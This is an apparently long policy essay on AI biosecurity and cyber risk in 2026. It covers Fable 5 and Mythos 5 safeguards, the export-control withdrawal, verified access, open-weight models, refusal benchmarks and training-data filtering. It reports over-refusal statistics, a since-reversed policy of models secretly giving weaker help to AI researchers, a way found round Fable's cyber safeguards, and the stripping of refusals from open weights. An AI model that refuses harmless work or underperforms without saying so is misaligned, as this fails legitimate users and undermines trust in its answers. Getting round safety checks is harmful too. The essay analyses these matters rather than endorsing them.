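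If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies a release partly by its own small share of that risk, its rules require it to explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must also approve. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the August 2026 report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. The rules allow Anthropic to use the argument but make it harder to do so quietly.

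The argument is weaker for undiscovered dangers. If one model can already provide the facts about an existing weapon, a second model with the same facts adds little risk. But models doing original research may explore different possibilities, and the chance that somebody finds a new recipe depends on the total amount of searching. So a company can't assume that its research model adds no risk just because a rival already has one.

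### The cost of being careful alone

Amodei writes that the classifiers used as safeguards on some of Anthropic's models account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of inference, or running a model to answer users. If a company spent $10 billion a year on inference and its classifiers made up that share, dropping them would save nearly $500 million. Its users would notice little change other than fewer refusals.

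Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company saves money by removing its classifiers, whatever its rivals do, but everyone is less safe if they all do it. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company. The company would suffer too if investigators traced a massacre to its model, but the savings are certain and an attack is unlikely in any one year.

Five per cent alone may not make a careful company abandon its safeguards, especially if its customers value its reputation. But the figure could rise. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, adopted as Astra approached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, uses about 20 per cent more computing power. Google warns that its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

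Competition has already changed what Anthropic promises. Its earlier policies committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits, regardless of competitors, to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

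For models that could help develop novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make safeguards and security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers can't reliably get past them. It doesn't promise to meet that standard itself, but it does promise to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all of them have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. These promises cover only models that can automate AI research, so they wouldn't apply to a model that crossed the threshold for novel weapons but not the one for AI research. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

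Anthropic therefore recommends more protection than it is willing to guarantee. It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their models are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

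## What have developers restricted, and at what cost?

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched two new models, a US government order led it to withdraw them worldwide. The order overrode Anthropic's judgement that the models were safe to release, though this was not the kind of outside check the company had in mind. The dispute was about cyberattacks, not weapons that kill large numbers of people, but it shows how restrictions work in practice, and much of the burden fell on biologists.

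### A two-month head start

In early April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect important software, under Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the group at about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. By June Anthropic was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

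The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the limited release gave defenders time to fix those flaws before attackers had models as capable. That head start is useful because a repaired flaw stays repaired, however good the attacker's model is. But two months would do very little to protect the public from a biological weapon unless somebody already had a defence and only needed to distribute it.

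Anthropic said in April that it hoped to give everyone a Mythos-class model once its safeguards were strong enough. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release. Axios (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that a public version came less than three months after that judgement.

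Anthropic's explanation is that the safeguards had improved. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past them without finding one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short trial. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, and wrote that it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly". The evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

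### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. It released the same underlying model to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The same happened when they detected distillation, which means using the model's answers to train a competitor. Fable notified the user of each switch. For most people, an answer from Opus was much better than a refusal.

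Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and the models had become better at practical scientific work. It therefore had Opus handle most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they looked dangerous.

Blocking a whole subject is a crude way to deal with dangers that are not on any list. The company doesn't need to know which questions within the subject are dangerous, but it also blocks most of the useful answers, and it gets no protection against a simple recipe from another subject.

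Another restriction immediately caused what Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, called a huge outcry. According to the models' documentation, they would give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, without saying so. After the outcry, Anthropic agreed to make these limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits appeal to a company trying to stop attackers because attackers learn less from them. But an honest researcher can't report a mistake they don't know about, and might rely on an answer that the company had deliberately made worse.

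### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and US rules can also treat sharing it with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

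Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

How much time Anthropic had is less certain. The Monexus' *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After US Export-Control Order* (2026) reported that the department gave it 90 minutes. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press coverage, reported that officials had first tried to persuade the company to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic said in its own statements that the order took effect immediately, but did not mention the 90 minutes or an earlier request.

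The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company thought the weakness was narrow and had exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked. It argued that recalling every model with a fault like this would more or less stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

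Commerce officials said much less in public. When the department partly relaxed the order two weeks later, its spokesman Benno Kass told reporters that it had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the detail therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale and had a strong incentive to describe the problem as minor. But the government let Fable return with a new classifier rather than a different model, which suggests officials came to think the problem could be fixed.

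On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known organisations more than they trusted classifiers to handle the whole public.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

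According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

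An order based on nationality was poorly suited to the problem. An American could have misused Fable as easily as anyone else, and most of the foreigners who lost access were presumably ordinary customers. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. But the department seems to have been able to use export control within hours, and a fairer process might have taken longer.

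Even an order that fast would have come too late if someone had obtained a simple recipe from Fable during its three days of public use.

### Who pays for false alarms

Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average at launch, according to Anthropic. That average covers all users, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. Suppose that 2 per cent of sessions were about biology, and that the classifiers redirected all of them along with 2 per cent of the other sessions. The overall figure would be just under 4 per cent, even though Fable answered no questions about biology.

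Nearly all of the interrupted users must have been harmless, because so few people are planning an attack. If 10,000 out of a million sessions set off the biology safeguards, and ten of those came from people who meant harm, 99.9 per cent of the alarms would be false. If better classifiers cut the alarms to 1,500 and still caught all ten, more than 99 per cent would still be false. A safeguard may therefore be worth having even when nearly all its alarms are false, depending on what those ten people could have done and how much each false alarm disrupts everyone else.

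Anthropic's own results give some idea of what biologists were missing. Its protein design experts found that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster, and the model produced strong candidates for nine of 14 possible drug targets. In September, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked as intended in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. But in *Claude accelerates protein design*, which reported some of this research, Anthropic admitted that its most capable model still blocked life science research for outside users.

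These figures come from a company's reports about its own product. Designing a protein that attaches to its target is only an early step towards a medicine, and most candidate drugs fail later for reasons a better design tool wouldn't fix. So although the figures show that biologists lost a useful tool, we can't infer from them that patients lost any particular treatment.

The loss also depends on how much worse the substitute model is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein design test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 per cent. If the gap in ordinary research is that small, a biologist sent to an Opus model loses little. But the switch alone then provides little protection, so the company must also rely on the weaker model's safeguards.

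The restrictions also reduced customers' privacy. Anthropic required businesses to let it keep their conversations with these models for 30 days, so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to delete almost all of it afterwards, but acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers. By September it had worked with more than 100 of them on a system that stores the data on the customer's side, and it exempted eligible customers from the rule until that system was ready.

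Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the September release could become a pattern for the industry, because companies now had to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. Fable 5.1 interrupted users for cybersecurity reasons about 60 per cent less often than Fable 5. Part of that improvement came from a policy change rather than better classifiers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the new model was allowed to look for software flaws, but not to write code to exploit them.

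### The August change

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. In its tests, Fable handed over 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now use it to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that virology, toxicology and requests about designing molecules remained off limits. The model therefore still wasn't suitable for professional research or drug development.

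Anthropic had rewritten the rules that tell the classifier what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It says that waiting to finish this work would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing the model with broad blocks gave users unaffected by them earlier access.

That is a reasonable defence of the June decision. Biologists were worse off than they would have been with an unrestricted Fable, but no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, because they could still use the Opus models. But the defence depends on Anthropic removing unnecessary blocks once it can. It removed most of those affecting ordinary users within two months, but professional biologists had to wait longer.

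| Date in 2026 | What everyone could use for biology | What approved biologists could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5, with most biology requests passed to Opus 4.8 | Access promised "in the coming weeks" |
| 7 August | Fable 5 for health, teaching and clinical questions; Opus 5 for research | Access still promised |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with similar limits | Mythos 5.1, for the first participants |
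| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards | Mythos 5.2, by application |

The change suggests that most of the early interruptions added little protection, since a better classifier could let those requests through. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Without knowing how often it misses such research, outsiders can't tell whether false alarms fell only because the classifier was more accurate or partly because Anthropic accepted more risk.

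Even a more accurate classifier would raise some false alarms, because some medical research uses the same methods as weapons research. Anthropic gives the example of a common blood pressure drug that came from work on snake venom. A classifier given only the request may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, so the company has to find out who is asking.

### Checking the person instead of the question

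Anthropic now does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved professionals get the Mythos version with biology safeguards designed for research, while its other safeguards stay on. A separate Cyber Verification Program does something similar for people who defend software. Anthropic developed the biology programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September, when only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it described both programmes as recently expanded and invited organisations to apply.

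Righetti thinks trained biologists are the group most likely to attempt a biological attack. But at his estimated rate, if a programme gave the strongest model to 10,000 people with biology doctorates, one of them would attempt an attack only about once every 330 years, even if the vetting did nothing. If almost anyone could follow a recipe, there would be two or three attempts a year. These estimates are very rough, but the difference is so large that verified access probably reduces the danger mostly by keeping the group small, and only secondarily by spotting bad intentions.

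Limiting access to a small group also puts some legitimate researchers at a disadvantage. A university with a compliance office can probably prove who it is and what it is doing more easily than a new company, an independent researcher or a laboratory in a poor country. The September limit to American organisations excluded all foreign biologists, including those working on vaccines and treatments. If the programmes grow to include them, the group's size will provide less protection and the quality of the vetting will matter more.

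### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI began building a similar system after it released ChatGPT agent in 2025 with the protections its policy requires for a High model. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have an agreement with the company. OpenAI also considers how well they manage biosafety and security. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. This is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra later declined about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions in one of OpenAI's biology tests.

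OpenAI and Anthropic now both have special access arrangements for biologists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for legitimate biological work once they provide extra information about themselves and their plans. Organisations that need its most capable biology models can ask for GPT-Rosalind, a separate life sciences model. Anthropic gives approved biologists the same model as everyone else, but with different safeguards.

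In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic take similar approaches. Both sell their strongest general models to the public, restrict what those models will do in biology, and relax the restrictions for organisations they have checked. George Liu had already enrolled in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme when he applied for Anthropic's equivalent, and he found the two similar, as he writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Anthropic went further in April, when it did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

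Google DeepMind also added protections before it was sure of the danger. Its tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it had not concluded that the model had reached the company's threshold. Google released the model in August 2025 to subscribers on its most expensive plan. A high price keeps many casual users away, but it isn't verified access, because nobody checks what a subscriber intends to do.

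Vetting by one company also protects people only as far as other companies are careful with similarly capable models. An organisation that Anthropic turned down would be just as dangerous if a rival accepted it or if it could download an equally capable open-weight model.

### What the record can't show

None of these cases shows that a restriction prevented an attack. An attacker who gives up because a model refuses to help usually leaves no evidence, and neither does a person who would never have succeeded. The worrying cases Anthropic described in September don't show whether an attack was prevented, because nobody knows what those scientists would have done next.

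We can also learn almost nothing from the absence of a catastrophe since June. On Righetti's estimates, the chance of getting through six months without a deliberate epidemic would be about 99.5 per cent if a powerful AI system without safeguards were available, and 99.9 per cent if it were not. Over ten years, the chances would be about 90 and 98.5 per cent. So a company could drop its safeguards, see no deliberate epidemic for a decade, and still have made a terrible decision.

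Some of the harm from caution is also invisible. Anthropic can count interrupted sessions and customers can complain, but nobody can identify a patient who would have recovered if a biologist had been able to use Fable in July. People debating over-blocking tend to focus on irritation because it is easy to observe. A delayed treatment or a prevented attack could matter far more, but people have to estimate both from models and guesses.

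The 2026 releases do show that the trade-off between access and safety was not fixed. Anthropic restored most ordinary uses of biology in about two months and began to give professionals access within three, while keeping research abilities from the general public. This supports a cautious start, at least when a company can offer a weaker model in the meantime and works to remove unnecessary blocks. It is much weaker support for broad blocks that last for years, because the harm to research would accumulate and the company would have had time to build better safeguards.

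Such decisions would be easier to judge if companies published how often their safeguards miss dangerous requests as well as how often they stop harmless ones. Testers can measure the misses without waiting for an attack, by sending requests that specialists have already classed as dangerous and counting how many get through. Publishing the total would be enough, so companies would not have to reveal which requests got through. Anthropic's August announcement gives a figure for the fall in interruptions but none for missed requests.

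## What changes when a model's weights are published?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it ran only on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights three days earlier, the order would have achieved very little, because people would already have downloaded and shared copies, and nobody could have found them all.

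A developer that publishes weights also gives up most of its other protections. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer can no longer detect misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards as people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model. Classifiers on the developer's service don't affect a copy that somebody runs privately, and people who have the weights can often reverse a model's training to refuse. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, therefore treats its refusal test results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

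Anthropic found five worrying cases of scientists using its models because it could see how the models were being used. When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused too few requests, OpenAI replaced that version. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never learn of such cases, and could fix weak refusals only in its next model.

### Testing for the worst version

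Testing a model before release is harder if its weights will be published. The company needs to know what the model could do after determined people have removed its safeguards, trained it further and given it better tools, whereas a company that hosts its model mainly needs to know what it will do with the safeguards on.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019, it tried to find out how capable an attacker could make them in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the work. They trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as they could in both subjects, as a well-resourced attacker might. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both. It did slightly better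 than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues judged that it did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it measured only what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025, and anyone can still apply newer methods to the same weights. The margin was also fairly thin. A few weeks earlier, as a precaution, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

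### How long does a closed model stay ahead?

The best open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests, finds the first public closed model that scored as high, and measures the gap as the age of that closed model's result. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry did the same for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

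| Comparison in 2026 | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 3 December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model | 93 days |
| Overall, 3 December (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| Overall, average since January, as of May (Epoch AI) | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
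| Cybersecurity, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. The two cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they don't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind since July. On AISI's own tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed.

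The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months when the questions were private and 4 to 6 when they were public. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the smaller figure may understate the gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Their lead could therefore be longer than the table suggests.

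None of these figures covers biology, where the gap in knowledge between open-weight and closed models may be much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 open-weight models on several of SecureBio's tests. On the text-only questions from the virology test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent, against 21.1 per cent for human experts. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released about three months after GLM-5.2, scored 58 per cent when SecureBio tested it. The comparison is rough, because the two evaluations used different sets of questions and treated refusals differently, and the test could miss a real gap in longer and harder work. But for written questions about known dangers, open-weight models may already be about as useful to attackers as closed ones.

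### What a few months are worth

A developer that withholds a dangerous ability therefore mostly delays its spread, unless the developers of open-weight models withhold it too. Anthropic blocked most biology questions when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within 148 days, anyone could download a model that scored higher overall than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, though that doesn't show it was as good at biology.

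Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of how many lives such a delay could save. In his model, a powerful assistant without safeguards adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so each month of delay would save an average of about 1,000 lives. A three-month delay would save about 3,000, which is a lot for one company's decision. But if the unprotected model then stayed available and nobody built a defence, the added deaths would continue at the same rate.

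The delay between closed and open-weight models helps much more if a defence is nearly ready. Suppose a defence takes four months to build, and work on it starts when a closed model first shows the ability. If an open-weight model follows after three months, the public is exposed for one month instead of four. If the defence takes five years, the same three months shorten the exposure by only 5 per cent. If nobody starts work until the open-weight model appears, the delay doesn't shorten the exposure.

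Cybersecurity is closer to the four-month case, because a programmer can often repair a flaw in weeks. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. But a few months may not be enough, even in cybersecurity. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush to patch software in October, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities, that strained the people responding. Biological defences such as vaccines usually take longer.

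If a simple recipe hasn't been discovered yet, the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones gives somebody a chance to find the danger first and prepare for it quietly. They would have to search with the strongest closed models, and the search would raise the same secrecy problems as a map of dangerous technologies. If nobody searches, withholding a model leaves the world no better prepared when an open-weight one catches up.

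Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lead by removing an ability before publication. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. How much this helps depends on how hard it is for others to train the ability back in.

### Refusals across 52 models

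SecureBio has also measured how willing models are to answer dangerous questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models from ten developers 542 biology questions, ten times each. Specialists wrote 398 of the questions as ones that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The other 144 were harmless, though many were close to a dangerous subject.

The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing the most. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss refused the most, at 47.1 per cent, but it still answered more than half. The drawback of Claude Sonnet 4.6's caution was that it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 per cent.

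Marshall and colleagues retested four of the closed models in July, some weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, and it still answered almost as many harmless ones. The refusal rate on dangerous questions had fallen by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20. A company that hosts its model can improve its protection after release, or weaken it without telling anyone. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

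Reflection's report from November includes newer open-weight models, and two did better than gpt-oss. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent of the dangerous questions, Reflection's own model, Beam, refused 64.6 per cent, and the larger gpt-oss refused 61.3 per cent. The other ten open-weight models refused 35.9 per cent or less. The result for gpt-oss is 14 points higher than in the original study. Reflection used different models to grade the answers, which probably explains much of the difference, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

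These scores measure whether a model answers, not whether its answers are correct. For open-weight models, they also describe only the version the developer published. They are a fair guide to what a casual user would get, but a poor one to what a determined attacker could get.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That seems right for questions open-weight models can answer well, but it is too pessimistic about abilities that only closed models have, because the safeguards protect people until an open-weight model catches up.

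### Leaving the knowledge out

If a developer removes dangerous documents from the training data, the model may learn much less that anyone could recover after the developer publishes its weights. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered documents related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

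The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the usual methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it.

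Anthropic reported a smaller effect at about the same time. Its filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about dangerous weapons, without noticeably harming the model's other abilities. That reduction is useful, but the model kept most of its advantage. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and a larger model may be able to use the harmless science that remains to work out some of what the filter removed.

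Developers have been slow to make full use of training data filtering. OpenAI filtered some material about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the data for gpt-oss. Reflection filtered Beam's data mainly for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and says it will filter for particular kinds of harm in future models. One difficulty is deciding what to remove. Marshall and colleagues defined a narrow set of subjects that they think developers should leave out of training altogether, and a wider set that approved scientists should still be able to ask about.

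Filtering dangerous documents out of a model's training data is a promising defence against known threats, because a novice depends on what specialists have already written down. It can't do much about an undiscovered simple recipe, because there are no documents about the recipe to remove. A developer would have to leave out the ordinary science from which a model might work out the recipe, and nobody knows which science that is.

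### The case for publishing

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, including for safety. AISI relies on published weights for some of its research because certain experiments require access to a model's internals. Outside researchers can look for faults that a company has missed or would rather not disclose. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long cybersecurity test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested them against.

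People who use open-weight models also depend less on a few companies and one government. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days because of an American order, and in September the company offered its strongest biology model only to American organisations. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from those foreign customers. This independence is worth less to people who can't afford the computers needed to run the largest models, although they can usually rent access from several suppliers.

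Publishing a model's weights also helps defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

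Developers of open-weight models also argue that each release adds little to the danger. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. Its evidence included a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan involving a known biological threat. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives a novice material help.

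The trial suggests that most beginners make little or no progress in five hours. But everyone in it used a model, so it can't show how much either model helped. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 and earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing two averages. But a mass-casualty attack needs only one such person, so the outlier may be the most important result for judging that risk. With ten people in each group, the trial can't show whether such people are one in ten or one in a thousand.

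Publishing weights also affects the argument that a model is acceptable to release because it adds little risk. If several models together add a danger, companies or governments can remove it by withdrawing them all, unless one of them is open-weight. A series of releases that includes an open-weight model could therefore raise the risk permanently, even if each release adds almost nothing.

### When one mistake is enough

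Publishing weights brings benefits through a great many ordinary uses, and for most models these benefits probably outweigh the harm. But if simple recipes exist, one mistaken release could outweigh the benefits of all the others. A company that hosts a model might notice the first worrying conversation, block the subject and warn the government while only a few people knew. If the weights were published, that conversation would happen on somebody's own computer, where the company couldn't see it, and other people could keep making the same discovery for as long as they had the files.

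Publishing the weights matters less if the first person to learn the recipe posts it online, because withdrawing a hosted model wouldn't help either. It also matters less over time, since other developers would probably publish equally capable models within months. So the case against publishing is weak for a model that only matches what people can already download, and strongest for one that is clearly ahead of every open-weight model, particularly if it can do original research.

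One compromise is to offer a model as a service first and publish its weights after outsiders have had time to test it. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it published the weights only 11 days after announcing the model on 24 October. Government testers often start after publication, too late to affect the decision. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the weights came out, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for cyber risk did not appear to cover open-weight models.

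### Who decided about the bird flu papers

Scientists faced a similar choice in 2011, when two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both teams, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before publication. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the editors agreed to delay publication.

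In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In February a meeting of 22 experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board looked at revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The Dutch government required the Dutch team to get an export licence before sending its revised paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

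The compromise failed partly because nobody managed to set up a practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. AI companies can do roughly what the board wanted by hosting a model and verifying who uses it. The board could also change its mind in March because the editors had waited to publish. If the journals had published the details in December and the experts had then decided against it, it would have been too late to withhold them.

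The process was slow and improvised, and the closest vote suggests that even well-informed experts disagreed. Still, people with no stake in the papers examined them for months before publication, which was irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, but the developer usually makes that decision itself, while competing with other developers.

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Casper and three co-authors examine how release decisions could go wrong. A pre-mortem imagines that a failure has already happened and asks what led to it. They look for mistakes by developers, the companies that distribute models, and governments. This is sensible for open-weight models because the developer loses control once others have copies. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major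 attack with AI's help may occur. Writing these down beforehand is useful because after an attack almost any release decision could look like the obvious mistake.

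## What else could stop such a recipe from being used?

How much harm a model can do depends partly on protections outside the company that made it. An attacker who gets good advice from a model still fails if a supplier refuses an order, the police intervene, or doctors contain the outbreak early. Bostrom describes four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, prevent crimes through extremely effective policing, and govern the world well enough that states cooperate when the stakes are highest. He doubts restricting technology or changing motives could do enough. He thinks policing and global governance together could deal with most vulnerabilities, but he does not claim they would be worth their drawbacks.

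### Restricting technology and changing motives

Stopping technological progress altogether would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that succeeding would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thinks narrow restrictions make more sense. For example, he would discourage research that makes fissile material easier to produce, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for a weaker barrier to nuclear weapons. But such restrictions only work if people know which research is dangerous.

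He thinks changing motives is even less promising. If one attacker could devastate civilisation, the number of people willing to do it would have to fall to zero. Even if it took many attackers, he thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many would be needed.

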